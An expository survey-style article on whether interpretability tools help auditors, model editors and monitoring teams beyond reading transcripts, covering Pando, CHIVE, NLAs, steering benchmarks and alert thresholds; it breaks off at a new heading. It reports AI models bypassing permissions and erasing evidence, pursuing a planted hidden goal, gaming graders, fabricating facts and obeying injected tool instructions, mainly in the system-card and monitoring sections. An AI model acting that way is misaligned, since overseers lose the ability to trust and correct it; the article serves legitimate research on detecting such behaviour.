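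An auditor's baseline is usually what they could learn by talking to the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pando* that researchers may wrongly credit a white-box tool with finding a hidden behaviour that ordinary questioning would have revealed. They call this the elicitation confounder. To study it, they built a collection of 720 models, also called Pando, in which they could control how much questioning reveals.

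### Hidden rules in 720 small models

Each Pando model answers yes or no using ten facts. Some decide whether to buy a car, given facts such as its price, colour and horsepower. Others decide whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. The hidden rule is a decision tree, a series of questions like "Is the price above $30,000?" that ends in a yes or a no. It uses one to four of the ten facts. Zhong and colleagues drew the rules at random and trained Gemma 2 2B, a small model with public weights, to follow them. They kept only models that got more than 95% of new cases right.

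The models also differ in how they explain themselves. A third learned to follow each answer with the true reason, a third learned to give a false reason taken from a rule that uses none of the same facts, and the rest learned only to answer. To get an explanation from any of them, the researchers start the reply with the model's own answer and the word "because", and let the model continue.

Two more AI systems act as the recipient. GPT-5.1 receives ten cases with the model's answers, plus a tool's output on those cases, and writes a guess at the model's rule. GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 other cases, and the score is the share of those cases where its answers match the model's. The ten cases and the instructions are the same for every tool.

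The gradient tool calculates how much a slight change to each word's representation would affect the model's preference for "yes" over "no". Relevance patching is a modified version of this calculation. The table gives the average accuracy for each group of models.

| What GPT-5.1 gets besides the ten answers | Models trained only to answer | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
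|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models' own explanations were truthful, they were at least as useful as any white-box tool. When they weren't, relevance patching added about four points and gradients about three, while SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain. Each figure has a margin of error of around two points. Relevance patching's lead in the first column exceeds that margin, but the lead for gradients is less certain.

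The results behind these averages varied considerably. Rules that use a single fact were so easy that GPT-5.1 scored 94% with no tool. On rules that use two facts, relevance patching raised the score from 83.9% to 90.4%, and on rules that use four, every method scored close to chance. The tool also helped more when other evidence was scarce, leading by about ten points when GPT-5.1 saw only three answers.

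Relevance patching was much better at showing which facts mattered than the accuracies suggest. On a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and wrongly included facts, it raised the result from 61.6 to 78.4. But GPT-5.1 still had to work out the price limit from ten examples, and often got it wrong.

Another baseline makes the gains look smaller. Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that generates many decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten answers and predicts by majority vote. It uses nothing from inside the model, yet it scored 77.1% on models trained only to answer, and 78.5% on models with false explanations, almost level with relevance patching. The program has an unfair advantage because they designed it knowing that the rule is a decision tree, which an auditor of a real model wouldn't know. Still, its scores show that the ten answers contained more information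 than GPT-5.1 extracted from them.

### Why most of the tools didn't help

Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores on the car models depended on whether a fact was part of the hidden rule. The share was 56% for relevance patching but only 2% for the logit lens, where 47% of the variation depended on which fact was being scored. The logit lens might, for example, give "brand" a high score in every model, whether or not brand is part of that model's hidden rule.

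SAE scores were no better than chance at separating facts in the rule from other facts. A model has to represent a car's colour to read the sentence, so a feature for colour will be active even if colour has no effect on the decision. Gradients measure each word's effect on the answer, which is closer to what the recipient needs to know.

Perhaps nobody had yet found the right way to present the other tools' output. To test this, Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent try for about 25 hours to build a better recipient. The agent ran 78 experiments, including several with SAE features. It raised accuracy on the car models to 82.7%, from 80.7% with relevance patching, but found no new source of information.

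Pando's models are a weaker point. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 published models from Pando and found that the originals had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation. In their example, an original gave no reason for its decision when asked, while the retrained version did. Asking for an explanation may therefore look less useful in Pando than it would be with an undamaged model. But the logit lens's results also varied with the damage, so the damage could have hidden some real uplift.

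Wang and colleagues found the elicitation confounder in their own models with medical biases. The more often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning, the better an auditor did without any white-box tool (correlation of 0.79).

### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove that no tool can raise accuracy by more than a certain amount:

gain ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

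The symbols have the following meanings:

- X is a new case, and Y is the model's answer to it.
- D is the set of cases and answers that the recipient has already seen.
- V is the model's own explanation of what it does.
- W is the white-box tool's output.
- I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the conditional mutual information, which is how much W reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already has D, V and X. The formula measures it in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.
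- The gain is the increase in accuracy for a recipient who makes the best possible use of everything available.

Suppose the recipient has read the answers and the explanation and still thinks "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The tool's output then moves the probability of "yes" to either 60% or 40%. The recipient's accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, a gain of 10 points. The uncertainty falls from 0.693 nats to 0.673, so I is 0.020 and the formula's limit is √0.010, or about 10 points, which the actual gain almost reaches.

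The gain can also be far below it. A recipient who is already 90% sure of "yes" will keep guessing "yes" whether the tool moves the probability to 80% or to 100%, so its accuracy doesn't change even though it has learned something. The proof also uses the fact that the best guess is always the more probable answer. W can therefore help only by shifting the probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits their average shift for a given amount of information.

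If V states the rule truthfully and completely, almost no uncertainty about Y remains, so I is close to zero and no tool can add much. But this limit applies only to an ideal recipient. A real recipient can gain more than the formula allows if a tool's output draws attention to a pattern in D that it may have overlooked, or gain less, as the agents in AuditBench often did. Measured uplift therefore depends on the recipient as well as the tool.

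### Predicting the effect of an edit

Pando's rules were planted, and the behaviour of ordinary models may have quite different causes. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to test interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted, with answers they could still check. Nobody knows the true cause of such behaviour, but anyone with access to the model can edit the prompt and see whether the behaviour stops. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), automates these experiments.

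In one case, a program had a function called randomNum with inputs named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so with inputs of 10 and 2 it returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B, a larger relative of the Pando models, wrongly treated "max" as the upper limit in 26 of 30 replies. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, so the names had caused it.

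CHIVE starts by collecting 30 replies to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 then looks for unexpected behaviour in the replies, proposes possible causes and tests them, collecting another 30 replies after each edit to the prompt. A full investigation costs one or two dollars.

Each investigation yields up to four claims, each stating that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was 15 or less. The false claims are plausible because the investigator thought each edit worth trying. Karvonen and colleagues removed claims that were vague, couldn't be reproduced or involved several changes at once, which left 1,294 for Gemma.

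Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then estimated, without running the edit, how likely each claim was to be true. In the baseline condition it had only the transcript of the conversation in which the behaviour occurred. In the other conditions it could also inspect Gemma's activations up to five times, using an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. It could not change the activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment.

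Each score below is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

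None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also didn't help with a second target, the small model Qwen3-8B. Allowing more or fewer inspections made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 work overnight to improve the instructions and settings. Barez and colleagues cite this result in their survey when they say that making such tools clearly useful to AI agents is an open challenge.

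It is hard to say how much better the tools could have scored, because some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them. If so, even a perfect tool would score less than 1.

### What the outputs left out

To judge a claim, the predictor must determine whether one thing in the prompt causes another in the reply. The tools' outputs almost always described both things but hardly ever connected them. Karvonen and colleagues checked the NLA's descriptions for 479 true claims and found that they stated the causal link explicitly for only 3. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims but also for 30% of false ones, and combining them with the predictor's judgement of the transcript improved the score by only 0.001.

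This makes sense given how researchers train an NLA. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that training rewards a description for containing enough information to rebuild the activation, which it can do without describing what the activation does. "A program with inputs called max and min" may be enough to identify the activation, even though it leaves out the effect of those names on Gemma's answer.

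When the NLA's descriptions didn't mention a connection, Opus tended to conclude that there was none. Sometimes this was right. In one case, Gemma had recommended the model MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. Opus had to judge the claim that reminding Gemma that chatbots reply in natural language would change the recommendation. The descriptions didn't mention which models can generate text, so Opus lowered its probability for the claim from 50% to 25%. The reminder had no effect.

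The same inference failed when Gemma turned a tabloid headline about a television star who "gave the crew more than expected" into a story about secret charity. Replacing "crew" with "fans" removed the charity from the story, but the NLA's description at the word "crew" mentioned only a 1960s television programme, so Opus judged that the word didn't matter. Over the whole set, the NLA reduced Opus's accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%. A recipient shouldn't treat the omission of a cause from an NLA's output as evidence that the cause is absent.

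Karvonen and colleagues think this also explains why the same tools have done better on models with planted behaviours. If researchers have trained a model to keep a word secret, an auditor can look for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, which the recipient can already read.

They leave open whether activations contain the missing link. It might exist only in the model's weights or circuits, or it might be in the activations in a form current tools don't reveal. Their attempt to get it from the model itself was inconclusive. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, and it became about as good as Opus reading the transcript. But Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, did equally well, so there was no sign that Qwen was using knowledge only it had.

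### Readings in system cards

A system card is the report that a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's include interpretability readings, often on questions that no experiment can settle. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes two examples. While training Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about how it would be graded, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to give itself extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

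Three of the four researchers behind CHIVE work at Anthropic. Karvonen and colleagues stress that CHIVE is only a stand-in for the real use of these readings. Anyone who can run the edit doesn't need a tool to predict its effect, but for the behaviour in system cards there is usually no such experiment to run. That behaviour also tends to be more sophisticated than a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly, which would make the tools more useful.

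The claims are different too. A system card may state that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy", which is about what the model believed rather than what would have happened otherwise. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions had it thought doing so was illegitimate. CHIVE gives little reason to trust activation readings on such causal claims. Researchers also often take the reading after the model has acted, and a representation of past deception may be very different from an intention to deceive.

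Most case studies in system cards also lack a baseline. Without knowing what a careful reader would have concluded from the transcript alone, nobody can tell how much the tool added. Anthropic could easily fix this by giving the transcript to a model that hasn't seen the tool's output and publishing that model's conclusion alongside the one reached with the tool.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do offer another kind of support for one important use of NLAs, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Their NLAs reported such suspicions more often on tests than on real conversations, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to look realistic. However, a feature that responded only to artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out. A reader of the transcripts might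 also have noticed which ones looked artificial.

Karvonen and colleagues still value the tools because they provide evidence about internal states that no other method can obtain. Even a reading that only confirms what the transcript suggests can be useful, and a specific, surprising one may be worth more than the average output in their tests. But they think people should treat causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive until the tools show uplift on a test like CHIVE. That seems right, especially for an outside auditor, who can't follow up a suggestion as easily as Anthropic can.

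### Results in the tools' favour

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to AI agents investigating the model with the hidden goal of pleasing reward models. These agents found the root cause more often than agents using the baseline methods. Some succeeded without access to the training data, which the human team that failed had also lacked. The NLAs helped, but researchers had planted the goal, and Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that the results of interpretability tools depend strongly on how researchers trained the target model.

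The NLA's descriptions have helped researchers trace at least one fault that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to people who had written in English. According to the descriptions, the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

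Karvonen and colleagues asked whether the tool had been necessary. They described this behaviour and three others from the NLA paper to two older Claude models, without mentioning the causes, and asked each for its five best guesses. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked faulty training data first in 9 of 10 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 included it in its first three guesses in 6 of 10. Both did at least as well on nearly all the other cases. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, if a model can produce a short list containing the right answer for a few cents, a tool adds most by showing which item on the list is correct, and CHIVE found no uplift in that skill.

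Bazzani and Mossing tried to measure how well NLAs do on tasks like those auditors face. In one test, Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. Sometimes the square misled it, and sometimes it would have chosen the same wrong answer anyway. A judge had to use the NLA's description of the activation at the last square to tell which had happened. In another test, Qwen had to look up a fact with a broken tool and made up the answer without admitting it. The judge checked whether the NLA's descriptions indicated that the answer was invented, and wrongly flagged about 1% of honest transcripts.

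These tests show that an NLA can reveal such information, but not how much it adds, because the judge wasn't compared with one that read the transcript. An auditor might well notice from the transcript that no tool had returned the fact. The test with the misleading square is the most like CHIVE, since it concerns what Qwen would have done otherwise. It was also one of two tests on which several improvements to the NLA made little difference. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information of this kind.

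They do have a baseline for a third test, in which the explanations clearly helped. They gave Qwen pieces of writing and asked for the author's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. With almost all 32 wordings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations than from the writing itself. Its activations evidently contained clues about the author that it couldn't report when asked directly.

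Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the writing alone, so the NLA had less to add. This result supports using an NLA when the recipient is no more capable than the model it is examining, but gives less reason to use one when a stronger model can read the same text. An auditor of the most capable model available would have no stronger model to use. To find out whether an NLA would help that auditor, researchers would need to repeat the test with facts that the model has picked up but can't report. Bazzani and Mossing note that the three facts in this test would no longer work for a model like Opus.

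## Does an explanation tell an editor how to change the model?

An auditor sometimes only needs to know that a model represents something. An editor also needs to know how changing that representation will affect the model's behavior. A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to this, because a probe can accurately read information from a model even when changing the representation it reads wouldn't change the model's behavior as intended.

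Experiments that alter a model's activations can at least show which components affect the output. For a while, researchers edited the components these experiments identified, which seems a natural choice.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

In 2022, Meng and colleagues published ROME, a method that changes a fact in a language model by altering one weight matrix in one layer. They chose the layer with an experiment called causal tracing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether causal tracing was a good way to choose the layer.

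In one example of causal tracing, a model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 92%. The researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.1%. They then run the noisy prompt again, but at one position and a few neighbouring layers they copy in the activations from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those activations carry the information. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

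tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy)

To measure editing, they made the model state something false, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. If p is the probability of the false answer, the score is the share of the possible increase that the edit achieved:

edit success = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already knew. If tracing showed where to edit, a fact with a strong tracing effect at some layer should have been easier to change there. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edit, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

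This partly reflects how well ROME works. It scored 96% or more on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most informative on a task they designed to resemble it, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer to the noisy prompt.

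They suggest that each layer adds to what earlier layers have computed, so an edit at one layer can override a fact stored in other layers. On their reading, causal tracing finds where a model carries a piece of information, which is a different question from where an editor should intervene. So a successful edit is weak evidence that the producer has correctly located a fact, since the edit might have worked equally well elsewhere.

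Tracing was still useful because it drew attention to the last token of the subject (the end of "Space Needle"), and ROME works better on average when it targets that position. The experiments covered only short factual sentences and two models that are now old.

### Missed medical hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), Basu, Patel and colleagues gave language models 400 short medical cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed action. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and the other 200 were real messages from patients. Three physicians judged that 144 of the 400 contained a hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose model, identified 65 of those 144, or 45%.

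Probes on Qwen's activations did far better, with an AUROC of 98.2%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), also used in the CHIVE results, is here the chance that a random hazard scores higher than a random harmless case. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model's activations contain information about nearly all the hazards but that the model doesn't act on it. They tried four ways of closing this gap.

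The first method used Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named concepts that a user can turn up or down. On the physician-written cases, the best setting turned the 20 concepts most associated with a hazard all the way down, which is odd if the concepts do what their names suggest. The other methods used Qwen. SAE steering held 20 hazard-related features at the level they usually had when Qwen caught a hazard. The other two methods added a steering vector, which is the average activation for hazards Qwen caught minus the average for those it missed, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23.

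| Intervention | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts turned down (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts turned down (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Layer 22 direction, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Layer 23 direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
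| Layer 23 direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Concept steering fixed a fifth of the missed hazards, but steering with random concepts fixed more. Without that comparison, someone could have reported only the first result. At strength 1, the layer 23 direction also did no better than a random one. At strength 5, it fixed ten more hazards than it broke, while the random direction broke six more than it fixed. Strength 10 gave the best result, but the researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at that strength.

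Even that result left 60 of the 79 missed hazards unfixed, and it may be too favourable. The researchers appear to have computed the direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on. The comparison also leaves out the 256 harmless cases, so a direction that made Qwen recommend a doctor to everybody would do well on it, fixing missed hazards and breaking no correct detections.

The gap between knowledge and action may also be smaller than it looks. A program counted a hazard as caught only if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "contact your provider". With a better list of phrases, Qwen's baseline rises from 45% to 73%, so about 40 of the 79 misses were probably scoring mistakes. Basu and colleagues answer that the scoring treats steered and unsteered replies alike. But steering might have "fixed" some replies only by changing their wording, from "the patient's healthcare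 provider" to "your provider".

The 98.2% is hard to interpret too. Of the 144 hazards, 132 came from the physician, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A probe that detected only who wrote the text would therefore score about 83%. The probe also reached 96% at the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text, so vocabulary may account for much of the signal. In that case, the model may not have represented the hazards in any useful sense.

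The SAE result is the weakest evidence about SAEs in general. The researchers trained theirs on just these 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on a typical token, whereas good SAEs have perhaps ten to a few hundred. No output changed when they altered features, even random ones. They think later layers compensated for the change, but a fault in the set-up is worth ruling out.

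The study is thus decent evidence that these particular edits worked badly on two small models, but much weaker evidence that the models contained the right answer all along.

### AxBench

Better evidence that detecting and changing come apart is available from a benchmark that measures both on the same concepts. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts from the labels of published SAEs for two small Gemma models. For detection, each method had to separate texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. For steering, it had to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary requests. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the request (I) and fluency (F), and the overall score is their harmonic mean:

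score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any of the three is 0

An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores nothing.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
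| SAE feature chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe is among the best methods for detecting concepts but nearly the worst for steering. Choosing the SAE feature that best detects a concept, instead of the one whose label matches it, greatly improves detection but slightly worsens steering.

Suppose, for example, that one number in the activations is the concept plus some background, and another is the background alone. The best detector subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the background. Steering along the detector's direction raises the first number but also lowers the second, which may affect something unrelated to the concept.

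Researchers have since improved on several of these scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that bad labels had hurt the SAEs' scores. They matched features to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange forum posts, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength for each. On several forums, SAE steering then came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, though it still trailed prompting. The features could do more than their labels suggested, so some of the original failure came from the handoff. But Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts that had a good feature, while an editor usually starts with a concept and may find no such feature. They also describe feature steering as "*controlled* damage" and consider it less useful in production.

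In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. Their method replaces each activation h with h + αλ(h)v, where the learned function λ(h) sets the strength for each token. It compares well with prompting on AxBench.

AxBench checks for only two kinds of harm, irrelevance and poor fluency. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, and also measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. Any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage overall. The side effects tended to be larger when requests were in a language other than the one used for training,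 even where the steering still worked. A producer who tested an edit only in English could easily miss these larger side effects.

Fine-tuning has improved too. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a LoRA score of 0.914 on the smaller Gemma model, compared with about 0.64 originally. The settings may differ, but an editor should be wary of a method that beats only the 2025 baselines.

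Prompting has an advantage on this benchmark because developers train chat models to follow instructions, and "mention baseball" is an easy one. Some edits are harder to request in a prompt. Wu and colleagues mention an earlier project in which SAEs did best at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns) in code.

### An edit that prompting could not replace

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied AI agents that ask unnecessary questions. For example, a user says "ship the draft addressed to Sam", and the agent asks which draft even though only one is addressed to Sam. The researchers needed models that made this mistake often but not always, and five of thirteen candidates qualified.

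The researchers trained one probe to predict whether the model was about to ask a question, and another to detect whether the request was ambiguous. Just before the reply, they changed the activation's score along each probe's direction. Changing the first score made the model act instead of asking in 72% to 100% of the cases where it had asked unnecessarily, depending on the model. In four of the five models, the second probe correctly classified the request as clear from the activations even when the model asked. Changing the second score, which the researchers tried in two of those four models, prevented at most 1 question in 74.

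An editor who learned only that the model represents ambiguity might have tried to improve that representation, which wasn't the problem. Even the probe that predicted the behaviour did not always give the best direction for changing it. On Gemma, a direction made by contrasting the instructions "always ask" and "never ask" changed all 76 decisions, while the probe's direction changed 9 at a comparable setting. Ten SAE features also predicted Gemma's decision almost perfectly, but setting them to new values changed only 7 of 78 decisions.

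The edit was useful, at least in this small artificial workspace. On Qwen, Zavattari and colleagues applied it only when the two probes disagreed, that is, when the request was clear but the model was about to ask a question. Over three runs of 200 new requests, total failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. The model still asked nearly all the questions it should have. An instruction not to ask unnecessary questions made the results worse in every run, although a better prompt might have done better.

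Making the change permanent was less predictable. The researchers fine-tuned each model twice on the same corrections, once in only the layers where the edit had worked and once in all layers. On Qwen, the restricted version passed every test, while the full version made the model stop asking some necessary questions. On Gemma, the restricted version made the model stop asking questions altogether, while the full version was fine. The full version was usually the safer choice on the other models too. The researchers wrote down two rules in advance to predict when the restricted version would do better, and both failed. These results seem to support the lesson from 2023 that finding a place where an intervention works doesn't show that training should be confined to it.

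They had also begun with a different fault, in which agents repeated questions the user had already answered. The repetition stopped when the software showed the agent its own previous question, so the model didn't need editing.

### What happened when people could steer

In most of these experiments, a method's producers use it themselves. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, instead had eight machine learning researchers and engineers try steering, which seven of them had never used. The model was CLIP, which matches images with text. In one task, writing placed over an image led CLIP to misclassify it. In the other, replacing a man with a woman moved CLIP's answer towards a lower-status job.

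The participants first saw which SAE features had contributed most to each answer, with example images. They then got sliders that could switch a feature off or double it. All eight corrected both faults, in about two attempts on average. One completed the first task in four attempts without recognising the problem or finding the feature responsible. Before steering, some had based their trust in the explanations on whether they sounded plausible, but afterwards six based it on how the model responded.

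This is encouraging for dividing the work, since people could use features that others had made and labelled. But the tool showed the correct answer, the faults were easy to see, and success meant correcting one image at a time. Nobody measured how the changes affected other images. Switching off the feature for "woman" may correct a job title in one image, but doing so for every image could stop CLIP from recognising women. Three participants worried about such side effects, and one asked for a score showing whether fixing one image was worth the effects on others.

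### What an editor should require

An editor should first ask for the intervention's measured effect on cases that the producer did not use to build it. A probe's accuracy or a feature's label can't replace that measurement.

Side effects need their own figures, including how often the edit breaks behaviour that was already right. Suppose a model misses a share e of hazards, and an edit fixes a share r of the misses and breaks a share q of the correct detections. The edit increases the number of hazards caught only if

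e · r > (1 − e) · q.

The best edit in the study by Basu and colleagues corrects 24% of the hazards the model missed (r) but makes it miss 6% of those it caught (q), so the edit helps only if the model's miss rate (e) is above about 20%. On a model that catches 90 out of 100 hazards, an edit with the same rates would correct two or three misses and cause five or six new ones. The producer can measure r and q, but e depends on the editor's own model and users. The editor also has to count false alarms, which this formula leaves out.

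The third requirement is a control that pushes the activations equally far, at the same place, in random directions. Zavattari and colleagues tested random directions only at the milder of two strengths. These changed almost nothing, but they also barely moved the activations, so the researchers can't rule out that any strong push would have stopped some of the questions. On Qwen, however, 95% of the edited replies acted on the correct item, which a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce.

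The specification sheet for "medical emergency" has only one figure about editing, which is that strengthening the feature moved the advice earlier in 9 of 200 replies. If random directions of the same size also moved it earlier in 8, the feature contributed almost nothing, but if they did so in none, the feature had a real but small effect. The editing team can run this control without knowing how the producer found the feature, if it can alter the chatbot's activations and read the replies.

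## Can the recipient tell when an explanation is wrong?

Someone who edits a model based on a bad explanation can see the edit fail. A monitoring team gets much less feedback, because nobody reads the conversations that don't trigger an alert. The team learns most of what it knows about a detector's mistakes from the producer, and has to use that information to choose an alert threshold.

### Why most alerts are false

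As with "medical emergency", most of a detector's alerts are false when what it detects is rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a company's 100,000 conversations is harmful. A detector that catches 90% of those and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest gives 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its alerts are right. For half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar figure, with 47.4% of alerts right if the detector flags 0.1% of harmless cases. The detector's AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the harm is, so the recipient can't tell from it that most alerts will be false.

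*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) recounts that Axelsson made the argument about systems that detect computer intrusions. It cites measurements from a real security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched a rule, but the activity had a legitimate business reason, so even a correct match can waste a reviewer's time.

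The share isn't always so low. *ADR* (2026) describes a deployed system that monitors companies' AI agents without using activations. Analysts judged 34% of its alerts true, 17% correct but harmless (mostly from internal security testers) and 49% false. Leaked passwords and other secrets are fairly common in that setting, and two automated stages had screened the sessions before the analysts saw them.

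### How the threshold ends up in the wrong place

It is tempting to read a detector's score as a probability. Say the company would accept nine wasted reviews for every harmful conversation it finds, so it wants an alert whenever the chance of harm is above 10%. The producer trained the detector on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, and on that mixture its scores are perfectly calibrated. A score s of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that a conversation is harmful. But in the company's traffic, where a share b of conversations is harmful, the odds are

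s/(1 − s) × b/(1 − b) = 9 × 1/999 ≈ 0.009,

or a chance of just under 1%. The company should set its threshold at 0.991, and if it takes the scores at face value it will set it at 0.1. Even this correction assumes that harmful conversations look the same in training as in use, and likewise harmless ones.

A safer method, whatever the score is supposed to mean, is for the recipient to score a set of harmless cases and put the threshold where only an acceptable share of them exceeds it. Xueping Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested how well such thresholds hold up. The monitors read the activations of a small AI agent just after it received tool output containing an attacker's instructions, and predicted whether the agent would obey them. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. Another monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold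 meant for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

This is possible because AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that would produce more alerts than the reviewers could handle. Gao had planned on at least 40 such cases and calls the result insufficiently supported. In two other tests, monitors that combined activations with the visible text caught 64% and 72% at the same setting, so the failure isn't universal.

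The recipient also has to decide whether a case is a single step or a whole task. If a detector raises a false alarm on 5% of an agent's steps, and its errors are independent, a harmless ten-step task has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of setting off at least one. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports this problem with a probe for agents that are about to leak information. A threshold that looked strict for single calls to the model flagged a sizeable share of the episodes in which the agent had refused. When the researchers instead set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate per episode, the probe caught only about a third of the leaking episodes before the first leak.

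To be confident that a threshold will rarely raise false alarms, the recipient needs many harmless cases. Suppose the recipient sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. With probability 0.95^m, none of them comes from the top-scoring 5% of harmless cases, and the true false-alarm rate is then above 5%. To be 95% sure of avoiding this, the recipient needs 0.95^m ≤ 0.05, or at least 59 cases. Limiting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% with the same confidence takes nearly 3,000. These cases should come from the recipient's own traffic, which the producer may never have seen.

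### Probes in deployed products

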